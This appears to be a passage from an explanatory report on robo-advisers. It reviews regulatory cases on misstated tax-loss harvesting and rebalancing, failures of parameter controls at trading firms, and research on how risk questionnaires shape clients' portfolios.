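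Betterment had faced the same kind of conflict between two settings, but it gave up harvests to avoid wash sales, while Wealthfront accepted some wash sales and kept harvesting. Either can be the better choice, depending on the amounts. If a sale harvests a $1,000 loss and a later purchase postpones $50 of it, the client is still well ahead. Wealthfront's mistake was to promise the stricter rule. The SEC found that the firm had no written procedures designed to check whether the white paper matched what the software did.

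The cost to clients was small. Wash sales amounted to about 2.3% of the losses Wealthfront harvested from 2014 to 2016, according to both the order and the firm's reply. By Wealthfront's figures, they lowered the average client's annual harvesting yield from 5.8% to 5.67%. If the yield means harvested losses as a share of the account, a client with $20,000 would have had about $27 less in losses to use each year, worth $4 at a 15% tax rate, and much of that benefit was only delayed. If the whole effect fell on 31% of accounts, and these were of average size, those clients lost the immediate use of about 7% of their harvested losses, or $13 a year in tax.

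These estimates are approximate because the two percentages cover different periods. The 2.3% leaves out the first 15 months of the false statement and includes more than seven months after it ended. If the software handled wash sales better from mid-2016, the rate before then would have been higher than 2.3%.

Wealthfront's clients had a somewhat better chance of noticing the problem than Betterment's. American brokers generally report wash sales within an account on the client's yearly tax form, so a careful client could have found losses there that the tax rules had postponed. But the client would also have had to remember the promise in the white paper and know that the purchase that triggered the wash sale came from Wealthfront's software rather than a trade in an outside account.

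### Wahed's missing rebalancing

Wahed told clients that it "continuously monitors and periodically rebalances" each portfolio. It described on its website when it rebalanced and advertised the service at no extra charge. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022), from at least September 2018 to July 2019 the firm did no rebalancing and had no policy for it, written or verbal. Clients with less than $100,000 were paying 0.79% a year, about three times the typical robo-adviser's fee.

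Wahed divided clients' money among stocks, gold, Islamic bonds and cash according to their stated tolerance for risk. Without rebalancing, that setting determines the portfolio on the first day and has less and less effect on it afterwards. This could happen without a coding error, because the software had no rebalancing rule to follow.

The effect on clients depended on the markets, which happened to move in a way that made it hard to notice. US stocks fell by almost 20% between late September and Christmas Eve 2018 and had fully recovered by the following summer. If a $20,000 portfolio held 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and bonds stayed flat, a 20% fall would reduce the stock share to 54.5%, and a five-point rule would trigger a purchase of $960 of stocks. Once stocks returned to their old price, the portfolio would be worth $20,240 with rebalancing and $20,000 without it. But the portfolio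 that was not rebalanced would also be back at exactly 60/40, so a client who checked it in July would conclude that Wahed had been rebalancing it.

The $240 does not measure what Wahed's clients lost, because the client would have been better off without the purchase if stocks had kept falling. The SEC did not estimate clients' losses. Wahed's failure was that for ten months it let market movements determine clients' risk levels while telling clients it was looking after them.

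The portfolios matched Wahed's plans again in July 2019, when the firm launched its own fund. Wahed sold clients' individual stocks and put more than $13 million of their money into the fund without first disclosing its interest in doing so, much as SoFi Wealth had done three months earlier. These sales show that Wahed was able to trade in all these accounts at once.

According to the SEC (2022), one of its examinations led to this investigation too, and Wahed paid a $300,000 penalty and agreed to hire an independent compliance consultant. IFN Fintech reported that Wahed's global risk officer, Umer Suleman, wrote that the firm could not publicly deny the allegations but did not accept them as accurate or complete. He added that they concerned events from about three years earlier, and that Wahed had since invested heavily in its risk, legal and compliance teams. He offered no evidence that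 the firm had rebalanced the accounts, though he could hardly have done so under the SEC's policy at the time.

### What Betterment and Wealthfront promise now

Betterment's current terms are more accurate and promise less. Its *Tax Loss Harvesting Disclosure*, updated in July 2026, warns that combining portfolio strategies may reduce harvesting, and that the software may allow a wash sale if the expected benefit of the harvest outweighs the cost. The current white paper says the service scans portfolios "regularly". Betterment also reserves the right to limit or postpone harvesting on any day, for one account or many.

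A firm can pass the test of fidelity more easily by promising less. If Betterment switched to scanning every other day, it would probably not contradict the word "regularly" in its white paper. Clients are still better off with an honest description than a false one, but such a vague description gives them little to hold the firm to.

Visibility has improved more, because Betterment's clients can now open a tool that estimates how much tax the service has saved them, this year and in total. A client whose total stayed at zero through a sharp market fall would have good reason to ask why, and would no longer need to infer the problem from missing emails. But the tool can't show which losses the software should have harvested and didn't, so a partial failure, such as scanning only every other day, would be as hard to spot as before.

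Wealthfront tells its shareholders that it tests its software rigorously before using it and monitors it periodically afterwards. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, it also warns that the software "may not perform as intended" because of errors in design or implementation. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Wealthfront adds that it can provide investment advice only through its software, so no human advisers could take over if the software failed.

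Outside advisers who use Betterment's platform can set a yearly target for the taxable gains that rebalancing may create in a client's account. Betterment's *Tax Smart Transition Features Disclosure* (updated in September 2026) states that clients can't see this target and may exceed it through their own transactions. Before a withdrawal, Betterment warns clients that it will affect a setting their adviser has chosen.

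## Parameters that staff changed or entered without effective review

The cases against robo-advisers mostly concern what the firms told clients, so they contain fairly little about how staff check models and parameters. Better evidence comes from the hedge fund manager Two Sigma, the fund manager AXA Rosenberg and Citigroup's London trading business. None of them is a robo-adviser, but their staff set parameters similar to those of robo-advisers, such as return forecasts, risk estimates and trading limits. Regulators also described their internal controls in detail, including how many lines of a warning fitted on a trader's screen.

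Regulators took up these cases because something had gone wrong, so they show how professional controls can fail but not how often.

### Two Sigma's automatic approvals

Two Sigma trades for its clients using computer models that forecast how securities will perform. According to the SEC's January 2025 order against the firm, employees warned in March 2019 that many staff could alter the parameters of live models. Staff could therefore change a model that had passed every pre-launch test while it was managing clients' money.

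More than three years later, in June 2022, Two Sigma began to require a written ticket for each change. But its systems carried out the tickets automatically, and nobody reviewed them.

The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, one of the firm's modellers, secretly manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. By the SEC's dates, he had been changing parameters for about seven months when the ticket requirement began, and he continued for more than a year afterwards.

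Often the modeller simply set a parameter to zero. The SEC alleges that the changes made his models effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while he told the firm that they were producing unique ones. A simplified formula shows how a zero could do this:

f = x - k × b

Here x is a new model's raw forecast for a stock, b is the part that existing models already predict, and k sets how much of that overlap to remove. Suppose x is 5% and b is 4%. With k = 1, the new model contributes 1%, and the firm's total forecast is 5%. With k = 0, the new model contributes the full 5%, the total rises to 9%, and the firm buys far more of the stock than it should. The new model also looks much better than it is, and the SEC alleges that Wu obtained millions of dollars in incentive pay this way.

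Some funds gained more than $400 million from the changes and others lost about $165 million. Clients' overall gain is a poor defence of the firm's oversight, because the clients who lost money did not share in the others' gains and the firm was trading in amounts it had not intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition excludes such good results because nobody's reasons produced them.

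The ticket was only a record of the change, because nobody had to approve the request before the change was made. An approval step needs someone who can refuse a request and knows enough to judge when to refuse. Records can still support oversight if someone reads them. A weekly list of the live parameters that staff had set to zero, with the names of those who changed them, would probably have exposed the pattern.

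Federal prosecutors in Manhattan also brought criminal charges against Wu in September 2025. Jay Clayton, the US Attorney there, said that Wu's employer had "trusted him to act with integrity" when creating models, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). With a working approval step, the firm would not have had to rely on that trust.

Two Sigma repaid the $165 million voluntarily during the SEC's investigation. Its two advisory businesses paid penalties of $45 million each to settle the case, as InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* (2025) reports. The penalties also covered agreements with departing employees that broke a rule protecting whistleblowers. Two Sigma said it had reported the issue itself in 2023 and had since made "a range of enhancements" to its policies, procedures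 and oversight.

Sanjay Wadhwa, then the SEC's acting head of enforcement, said that "doing nothing for years is not the answer". That is slightly unfair, because the firm did introduce the tickets. The tickets may even have made matters worse, if managers believed that requiring them had dealt with the 2019 warning.

### AXA Rosenberg's hidden coding error

Too many people could change Two Sigma's models, but the problem at AXA Rosenberg was that too few could look at the model. AXA Rosenberg's software chose stocks for institutional clients, largely without human involvement. Each client picked a benchmark, such as the S&P 500. One part of the software assessed companies' earnings and valuations, another part, the risk model, estimated risks, and an optimiser balanced the two. The risk model did much the same job as the table Σ in Wealthfront's calculation.

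In April 2007 the firm began using a new risk model, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). Some of the model's components produced percentages and others decimals, so the optimiser had to convert them to the same scale. Two programmers wrote the code linking the model to the optimiser and got the conversion wrong, so the optimiser gave far too little weight to common factor risks, such as a slump in one industry, which affect many companies at once.

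Suppose a portfolio's company-specific risks come to 3% after diversification, and its bet on one industry adds a separate risk of 5%. The total risk is √(3² + 5²), or 5.8%. If the optimiser reads the 5% as 0.05%, it calculates √(3² + 0.05²), or 3.0%. It then treats the industry bet as almost free of risk and does little to limit it.

The firm's simulations before the launch did not reveal the error, and nobody independently checked the programmers' work. Only a small, informal group had full access to the code, and none of its members was responsible for compliance. An employee found the error in June 2009, after more than two years, while comparing the risk model with its planned replacement.

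The employee wanted to fix the error immediately. But Barr Rosenberg, who had created the model, told staff not to reveal it or correct it straight away, according to InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life*. That September, the firm's investment committee approved a change to the risk model, but some members didn't know that there was an error or that the change was meant to fix it.

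Unlike Two Sigma's tickets, this change went to a committee that had the power to refuse it. But the committee lacked the facts, as Betterment's compliance staff did when they reviewed disclosures without knowing what the engineers had changed. The change was good, though the committee could as easily have approved a bad one.

AXA Rosenberg's clients complained that their portfolios were performing badly and were too exposed to certain industries. Institutional investors can compare their industry weights with a benchmark's, which few retail clients would think to do. But AXA Rosenberg's clients couldn't see the cause of the problems, and in July 2009 the firm told one of them that market volatility was to blame.

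The complaints did lead to the most effective oversight in the case. They prompted a team in London to start testing the model. The team reported to the firm's chief investment officer, not to the group that ran the model. By August it was close to finding the error, and in early September staff who knew about the error admitted that it existed. Independent testing can evidently work even when insiders are hiding something, although this team started almost two years after the error.

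The firm corrected the error in its US portfolios in September 2009 and in the rest by early November. It told the SEC only on March 31, 2010, after examiners had arrived at its offices, and told clients two weeks later. The error had affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The firm's policy required staff to report to senior managers any breakdown in risk controls that cost more than $25,000. The firm settled by repaying the losses and paying a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg received a lifetime ban from the securities business.

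### Citigroup's 711 warnings

At Citigroup, a person approved a mistaken order before it reached the market. On May 2, 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader in its London business meant to sell $58 million of European stocks. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

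The trader checked the entry before going on. One field normally showed the value of the basket, but its data feed was down, so the software substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore showed -58,000,000, which looked like the intended $58 million sale. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) is from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. It counts 65 hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and 646 soft warnings, which a trader can. One soft warning applied to the whole basket because the basket was over $100 million. That warning was at the bottom of the list, and because the feed was down, it showed only that the total could not be found.

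The trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read the whole list. The pop-up also had a button to cancel everything and another to override the soft warnings, and the trader clicked the override button. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The automatic controls stopped most of the basket:

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
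|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The soft warnings did not stop any of the orders. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of stocks in 14 minutes, including some from orders that the controls later suspended. A broad index of European stocks fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

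The trader was also the person who found the mistake, after opening a risk report for another reason and seeing a large position that should not have been there. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none. Its staff were reading newswires and phoning other desks to find out why the market was falling. Another team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

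Citigroup had no hard limit in London on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident entirely. The firm added it there 11 days after the incident.

Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile. That was probably sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed the new figure for over two years. A firm's settings can go out of date just as a client's risk score can, and Citigroup's software could not detect that the reason for the change had passed.

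The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

### Approval steps, warnings and hard limits

Citigroup's soft warnings depended on a person paying attention to messages that seldom mattered. The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that software may even train people to ignore such messages. There is some evidence for this from November 2020, when another trader on the same desk closed a similar pop-up that would have revealed a fault. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits.

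Suppose a desk gets 20 such warnings a day, or 5,000 a year, and one of them concerns a real error. A trader who spends a minute on each will spend 83 hours a year to catch that error. The bank should be willing to pay for those hours if the error would cost $48 million, but the checks will mostly feel like wasted time to the trader, because 4,999 of them find nothing wrong.

The FCA criticised the design of the pop-up, and a shorter list would surely help, but the trader also clicked through the final box, which was simple and showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended trade. Both messages went to the trader, who had made the mistake and already believed the order was right. A second person would not have started with that belief. Citigroup's internal auditors had found in 2020 that nobody was checking whether overrides of soft warnings in this system were appropriate, so managers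 had little chance of spotting a habit of clicking through.

A hard limit works even if nobody is paying attention, but it catches only large errors. The $4 billion limit in New York was 69 times the size of the intended trade. If the trader had added one zero and tried to sell $580 million, that limit would not have blocked the basket, and the $100 million soft warning would have been the only check on its total value. A much lower hard limit would block legitimate trades, and traders would press for exceptions. So firms need both hard limits and soft warnings, with warnings rare enough for people to read them.

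Hard limits can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's engineers switched off some duplicate checks in another trading system, and a software bug switched off several others they had meant to keep. Nobody at the firm realised until May, when the exchange noticed that the system had generated more than a million orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff got no alert because the control that should have triggered it was off.

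Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a cap on the size of automated price quotes about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the committee approval that the firm's policy required. They didn't know they needed approval. A cap that traders can raise themselves restrains them little more than a soft warning does. A hard limit therefore depends on an approval step for changes to it, and that step has to work better than Two Sigma's tickets did.

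The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money, and it gives some idea of what better practice looks like. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many had systems that blocked any order that breached a control. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small. Others looked for important changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Such checks seem particularly useful for parameters, because changing a one to a zero looks trivial in the code.

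Some of the ten firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for their controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. Approval from someone who doesn't understand a change is little more of a check than an automatically generated ticket. The FCA did not compare hard limits with soft warnings. It also based the review largely on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, so the findings are better evidence of what good design looks like than of how often controls work.

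The right control also depends on how much time there is for review. Citigroup's order caused its damage within minutes, so only an automatic limit could have prevented it reliably. A robo-adviser that revises its expected returns or swaps a fund can usually wait a day or two while a second person examines the change, runs it on sample accounts and asks why it is necessary. Real human approval is therefore much easier for most of a robo-adviser's firm settings than for a trading desk's orders.

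### The FCA's enforcement record on automated advisers

The FCA appears never to have fined an automated adviser over its algorithm. After its 2018 review, it warned that it would consider early intervention or enforcement where poor practice could harm consumers (Financial Planning Today, *FCA issues warning to firms over robo-advice*).

The lack of fines is weak evidence that the algorithms work well, partly because there have been few firms to fine. The seven discretionary services in the 2018 review made up over half of their market, so there were at most 13. If 13 firms operated for eight years and each had a 1% chance of a fine in any year, there would be a 35% chance of no fines.

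British regulators can also leave rules unenforced for years. The Prudential Regulation Authority's case against Citigroup was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), although the breaches went back to April 2018. In early 2025 the FCA fined a small trading platform under 2018 rules that it had never enforced before. Experts quoted by Hodge (2025), in the trade publication Compliance Week, warned firms not to assume that a lack of cases meant regulators weren't scrutinising them.

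The FCA can also find serious failings without imposing a fine. *Sapia agrees to pay more than £19m to WealthTek clients* (2026) explains that the FCA did not fine Sapia, which had failed to safeguard client money, because the firm cooperated and agreed to pay the affected clients. After the 2025 review of algorithmic trading, the FCA used attestations, in which a firm formally confirms that it is meeting a requirement, to make sure that two firms fixed problems. Unlike the Sapia case, this became public only when the FCA answered a freedom of information request, and its answer, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), did not name the firms.

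The absence of fines suggests that the FCA hasn't found a fault in an automated adviser's algorithm that it considered provable and serious enough to punish publicly. It doesn't show that the firms' staff or the FCA would notice such a fault, so an error like Betterment's could go unnoticed at a British firm for just as long. British clients also have no equivalent of the SEC's orders against robo-advisers, which name the firm, date the fault and often give the number of accounts affected.

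## How much clients' answers change their portfolios

Regulators have mostly criticised automated advisers' questionnaires for asking too little, while researchers have studied whether the answers clients do give affect their portfolios. If changing an answer leaves the portfolio the same, that answer gives the client no influence over how their money is invested, however carefully they considered it.

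Most robo-advisers keep their scoring models private, according to *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025), so clients usually can't look up which answers affect their portfolios. But anyone can fill in a questionnaire many times with different answers and compare the results.

### Testing a questionnaire from outside

The simplest audit compares two profiles that differ in one answer. Suppose our client in Ohio completes a questionnaire twice, saying first that they need the money in four years and then in 25. If the recommended share of stocks rises from 45% to 70%, the time horizon affects the recommendation. If the portfolio doesn't change, the firm may be ignoring the answer, or there may be another explanation.

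A hypothetical firm asks clients three questions. It gives 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 points for tolerance for losses; 0, 4 or 8 for time horizon; and 0 or 5 for experience. The firm adds up the points and moves the client to a riskier portfolio at every multiple of ten.

A beginner who gets 20 points for loss tolerance totals 20, 24 or 28, depending on the horizon, and all three totals lead to the same portfolio. The firm could truthfully say that it takes the horizon into account, though the horizon never affects what a beginner owns. An experienced client with the same loss tolerance totals 25, 29 or 33, and the longest horizon moves them up a portfolio. An auditor who tested only beginners would wrongly conclude that the firm ignores the horizon.

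A good audit therefore tests every combination of answers. This made-up questionnaire has 30, but a real one can have tens of thousands, so researchers write programs to enter the answers. Researchers have also begun to audit language models' financial advice, as in *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026).

### Which answers matter

In an early audit between April and June 2016, Tertilt and Scholz compared clients' answers with the resulting risk profiles and portfolios at seven German, three British and three American services. Ross (2019), in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, a summary for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, reports that robo-advisers asked fewer questions on average than human advisers, and that some of the questions had no bearing on the risk assessment. Tertilt and Scholz looked at each question separately and tried only some of the possible combinations,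 so they couldn't reliably rank the questions by importance.

Five years later, Scherer and Lehner published the most detailed audit, *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor* (2022). They collected about 243,000 recommendations from 16 German services, which managed roughly three-quarters of the money in that market. For each service, they used a regression to estimate how clients' answers affected the share of risky assets, meaning everything except bonds. To measure how much each question mattered, they shuffled its answers at random and checked how much worse the regression predicted that share.

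Questions about attitudes to risk mattered most at 12 of the 16 services. On average, the regressions explained about 82% of the variation in the risky share. At almost every service, three questions explained nearly as much as the full set.

Three services chose the portfolio based only on the client's answer to one question about risk. One of them, Solidvest, asked eight questions with 5,184 possible combinations of answers, but these led to only three portfolios. Half the combinations led to the most cautious portfolio and a quarter to each of the others. That pattern would fit a single question with four possible answers, two of which led to the most cautious portfolio.

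Scherer and Lehner published the full regression for Scalable Capital, the largest service in their sample. Its coefficients show how far the risky share moved, on average, when a client went from one end of a question's scale to the other:

| Answer changed | Change in risky share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tolerance for fluctuations | 56 |
| Goal (growing wealth instead of preserving it) | 12 |
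| Investment experience | 2.4 |
| Amount invested | 2.1 |
| Time horizon | 1.4 |
| Monthly income | 0.9 |
| Product knowledge | 0.5 |

For a client with €20,000, going from the lowest tolerance for fluctuations to the highest moved about €11,200 into risky assets, while going from the shortest investment horizon to the longest moved €280. A client who needed the money soon could still get a cautious portfolio, but only by expressing that need as a dislike of fluctuations or a wish to preserve wealth.

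At three services, investment experience mattered most, which surprised Scherer and Lehner because portfolio theory gives little reason to use it. They attribute this to European rules, which require firms to ask about experience and to question an inexperienced client's appetite for high risk. A beginner who wanted more stocks might therefore get fewer because of a judgement by the firm or its regulator. This may well protect some beginners, but it also weakens the effect of the client's stated preference.

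Some facts that should matter had no effect because the firms didn't ask about them. Suppose a young civil servant's future salary makes up 90% of their total wealth and is about as safe as a government bond. Putting all their savings in stocks would expose only 10% of their wealth to the market, which could be reasonable even for a cautious person. Someone whose job depends on the stock market might need the opposite advice. Only one of the 16 services asked about the client's profession, and the answer had no significant effect.

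Scherer and Lehner think firms know the theory but prefer to give advice that clients and regulators will find familiar. A firm might struggle to explain to a court why it had put all of a nervous civil servant's money in stocks.

The audit's percentages need careful interpretation because it gave every combination of answers the same weight, including combinations that few real people would choose. A regression can also account for nearly all the variation in portfolios even when they vary very little. Navigator's portfolios, for example, ranged from 22% to 63% in risky assets, whatever clients answered. The data are from June 2021, so individual services may have changed their scoring since.

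### The same client at different firms

In 2023 Morningstar compared seven American services using two imaginary investors, both with moderate risk tolerance. ThinkAdvisor's *Robo Portfolios Vary Widely for Same Client Profile* (2023) describes the results. The first investor was 30 and wanted to make a down payment on a house in seven years. The second was 40 and was saving for retirement in 25 years.

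Merrill recommended that the house buyer put 91% in stocks, while Schwab recommended 49% and E-Trade 44%. If stocks fell by 30% and everything else stayed flat, the house buyer would lose $2,730 of a $10,000 investment at Merrill and $1,320 at E-Trade. For the retirement saver, E-Trade recommended 44% in stocks and SigFig 87%, and the full range may be wider.

Some of this spread may come from the test. The services asked between six and 12 questions, and someone had to translate "moderate" into answers to each set, so two reasonable people might have chosen different answers.

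Four of the seven services recommended the same portfolio to both investors, although their horizons differed by 18 years. Amy Arnott, the Morningstar portfolio manager who led the comparison, said this "doesn't really make sense" and speculated that these firms gave more weight to risk tolerance than to horizon. A scoring threshold, like the one in the made-up questionnaire, could also explain the identical recommendations.

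Arnott's explanation looks right for two of the four. Morningstar's *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* (2025) criticised E-Trade's questionnaire for leaving out the client's investment horizon and total wealth. It also found that Merrill could recommend risky portfolios even for short-term goals that were already well funded. Betterment and Vanguard, by contrast, offer portfolios that become more cautious as the goal approaches, so the client's horizon continues to affect how the money is invested.

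Firms beyond these seven also disagree. In 2019, 53 American and German services recommended anything from 14% to 100% in stocks for the same moderate 48-year-old. The average was 56%, compared with 35% for a conservative version of the client and 73% for an aggressive one. The averages rose with risk tolerance, as they should, but the standard deviation between firms was at least 23 percentage points for each version, more than the 17-point difference between the moderate and aggressive averages.

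The three risk profiles explained 28% of the variation in the share of stocks in recommended portfolios. Adding the firm's country and the mix of funds on its menu raised this to 58%. Firms tended to recommend more stocks when their menus were mostly stock funds, a factor unrelated to the client.

Choosing a firm may therefore affect a client's portfolio as much as anything they enter in the questionnaire. Few clients are well placed to make that choice. Morningstar's comparison began with 20 services, but only seven let people answer the questions without registering. At the others, a client would have to sign up before seeing the firm's recommendation.

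### How the order of the options changes the answers

A client's risk score can strongly affect their portfolio even when the firm has partly shaped that score. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial with a leading Chinese robo-adviser, reported in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*. The adviser's clients answer 11 questions, and their total score puts them in one of five risk categories.

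About half of the trial's 7,141 clients saw each question's options listed from the lowest score to the highest, and the rest saw them in reverse order. In the first group, 48% ended up in the riskiest category, compared with 57% in the second. The order of the options therefore determined whether about one client in 12 ended up in that category.

Showing the highest-scoring options first also seems to have affected what people bought. Among clients who invested in the firm's automated strategies, those who saw this order put an average of 3,280 yuan more into the one called Aggressive. That is sizeable compared with the average purchase of 27,840 yuan, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero. This order also made clients 2.5 percentage points less likely to use the automated strategies at all, so the two groups of buyers may have differed in other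 ways. Yan and colleagues suggest that some clients stayed out because they found the strategies matched to their inflated scores too risky.

The order of the answer options affects experienced investors too. Yan and colleagues also surveyed more than 3,000 members of an American investors' association, whose typical member is in his mid-60s and fairly wealthy. They asked how far a $100,000 investment could fall in a year before the loss became intolerable. The share of respondents who chose the largest loss, 40%, was 28% when that option was at the bottom of the list and 39% when it was at the top. The order did not affect answers to factual questions, such as the respondent's age.

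Chinese clients had to accept each recommended trade, whereas most American robo-advisers trade automatically once they have a risk score. Yan and colleagues therefore expect the effect on portfolios to be stronger in the United States, though they haven't tested this. They also warn that a firm could use the order of the options to steer clients towards products that earn it more, while the choices still appeared to be the clients' own. The trial doesn't show that any firm has done so.

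A firm has to list the answers in some order. It could randomise the order for each client, which would remove the bias on average but leave individual scores partly to chance. Asking the same question twice, with the answers in opposite orders, would at least reveal which clients are unsure.

### How much human advisers personalise

BETTER FINANCE's *Robo Advice Report 2018* was more favourable to automated advice than most audits. The organisation, which represents individual investors in Europe, tested a range of platforms with two invented clients, a millennial and a baby boomer. It judged the recommendations sufficiently personalised, "the way we assume traditional advisors would" personalise them. The evidence on human advisers suggests that matching them is a fairly low standard.

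Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. The clients' risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge together explained only 12% of the variation in how much they held in stocks. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%. Client characteristics and adviser identity together explained 30%.

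These advisers adjusted portfolios to their clients' risk tolerance. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% in stocks on average and the most risk-tolerant held 80%, a gap not much smaller than Scalable Capital's. But two similar clients could get very different portfolios from different advisers. An adviser three-quarters of the way up the range put 20 percentage points more of a client's portfolio in stocks than one a quarter of the way up.

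Cautious people may choose cautious advisers, or advisers may learn things about their clients that the data don't record. To test these explanations, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios became less like those of the old adviser's other clients and more like those of the new adviser's clients. An adviser's own investments also strongly predicted those of their clients.

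The 82% that Scherer and Lehner found measures something different from the 12%. Within one robo-adviser, the answers determine the whole recommendation, so the unexplained 18% reflects the simplicity of the regression. It is fairer to compare the 12% with the result across 53 services, where client profiles explained 28% of the variation and two facts about the firm roughly doubled that. Even this comparison somewhat overstates how much the software responds to clients' answers, because the three profiles were deliberately far apart, while many real clients are similar.

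Robo-advisers probably follow clients' stated preferences more consistently than human advisers do, but the choice of provider matters a great deal with either. The Canadian clients with human advisers paid 2.5% of their portfolio a year, including fund fees, which was 1.5 percentage points more than they would have paid for a life-cycle fund. A life-cycle fund adjusts its mix of investments according to the client's planned retirement date, so that date is the only answer it needs.

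### Are a few questions enough?

The best defence of short questionnaires is that a few good questions can be enough. *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that portfolio theory gives only a small set of sensible mixes of investments for any particular attitude to risk. A firm that knows a client's attitude may therefore not need to know much else. The paper adds that short, structured forms leave records that supervisors can check against the firm's stated process. Ross says firms need standard portfolios to keep their costs down.

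The textbook formula from earlier shows how much a client loses by holding a standard portfolio instead of a perfectly tailored one. If w is the risky share the client holds and w* is the best share for them, the yearly loss, as a percentage of the portfolio, is:

loss = ½ × g × s² × (w - w*)²

This follows from the same trade-off between reward and variance. With g = 3 and volatility of 16%, a client who is five percentage points away from the best share loses about 0.01% a year, or $2 on a $20,000 account. If a firm's portfolios are ten points apart, no client within the range they cover needs to be more than five points from the best share, so building a separate portfolio for every client would be a poor use of money.

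But the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best share, and a client who is 40 points away loses 0.61% a year, or $123. Offering only a few portfolios therefore does little harm, but putting a client in the wrong one can cost them more than the adviser's fee.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what the disagreement between firms costs. Merrill and E-Trade recommended stock shares 47 points apart for the house buyer, so at least one of them was off by 23.5 points or more. Under these assumptions, a 23.5-point error would cost this client 0.21% a year, nearly as much as a typical robo-adviser's fee.

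Short questionnaires also measure attitudes to risk less reliably. Ross reports that most of the questionnaires in the 2016 audit fell short on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether answers to related questions agree with each other. If k questions have an average correlation of r with one another, then:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3 between answers, four questions give an alpha of 0.63 and ten give 0.81. Researchers often want at least 0.7, which would take six questions. More questions help average out careless answers, but they don't remove a bias that pushes every answer the same way. The Chinese robo-adviser asked 11 questions, and the order of the options still changed its clients' scores.

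The defence therefore justifies the number of portfolios better than it justifies the choice of questions. Many services rely most on how clients feel about losses, and the layout of a form can change that kind of answer. They give less weight to when clients will need the money, a more factual question whose answer probably depends less on layout. On this evidence, Betterment's approach of putting time and spending needs ahead of feelings looks better, though it gives less say to clients who simply dislike risk.

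With most automated advisers, a client's answer about risk can move more than half of their money between stocks and bonds. For most people, that split matters more than which stock fund they own. Most other answers change the portfolio far less than you would expect from their place on the form. Clients can see which answers affect the recommendation by changing them one at a time before investing, provided the firm shows its recommendation before asking them to open an account.

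## Whether clients watch, intervene and benefit from doing so

Clients have good reason to revisit their answer about risk after they sign up, but few seem to do so. The most detailed evidence comes from the records of two investment firms, which show when clients logged in, what they held and how they traded.

### An Indian broker's portfolio tool

In July 2015 an Indian broker gave its clients a free tool called Portfolio Optimizer. It loaded a client's stocks, calculated the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio (expected return above cash, divided by volatility) and listed the trades needed to reach that mix. The client could place all the trades with one click, and none were placed without it. These clients could therefore approve or reject trades, which most robo-advisers' clients cannot do, and they could also set their own target for risk or return.

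*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) found that users set a target in less than 5% of cases, and that the median user ran the tool only once. The roughly 11,000 users were fairly attentive investors, logging in an average of 658 times each over about 22 months, compared with 433 times for the broker's other active clients.

D'Acunto and colleagues compared each client's account in the month before first using the tool with the month after. The effects depended on how many stocks the client already held. Clients with one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, their portfolios became much less volatile, and their returns improved. Clients with more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, traded more and paid more in fees, but their returns did not improve.

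The tool also seems to have reduced some common mistakes. For example, users' tendency to sell stocks that have risen and keep those that have fallen shrank by about 30%. Part of this drop is automatic, because the tool's own trades don't show this tendency.

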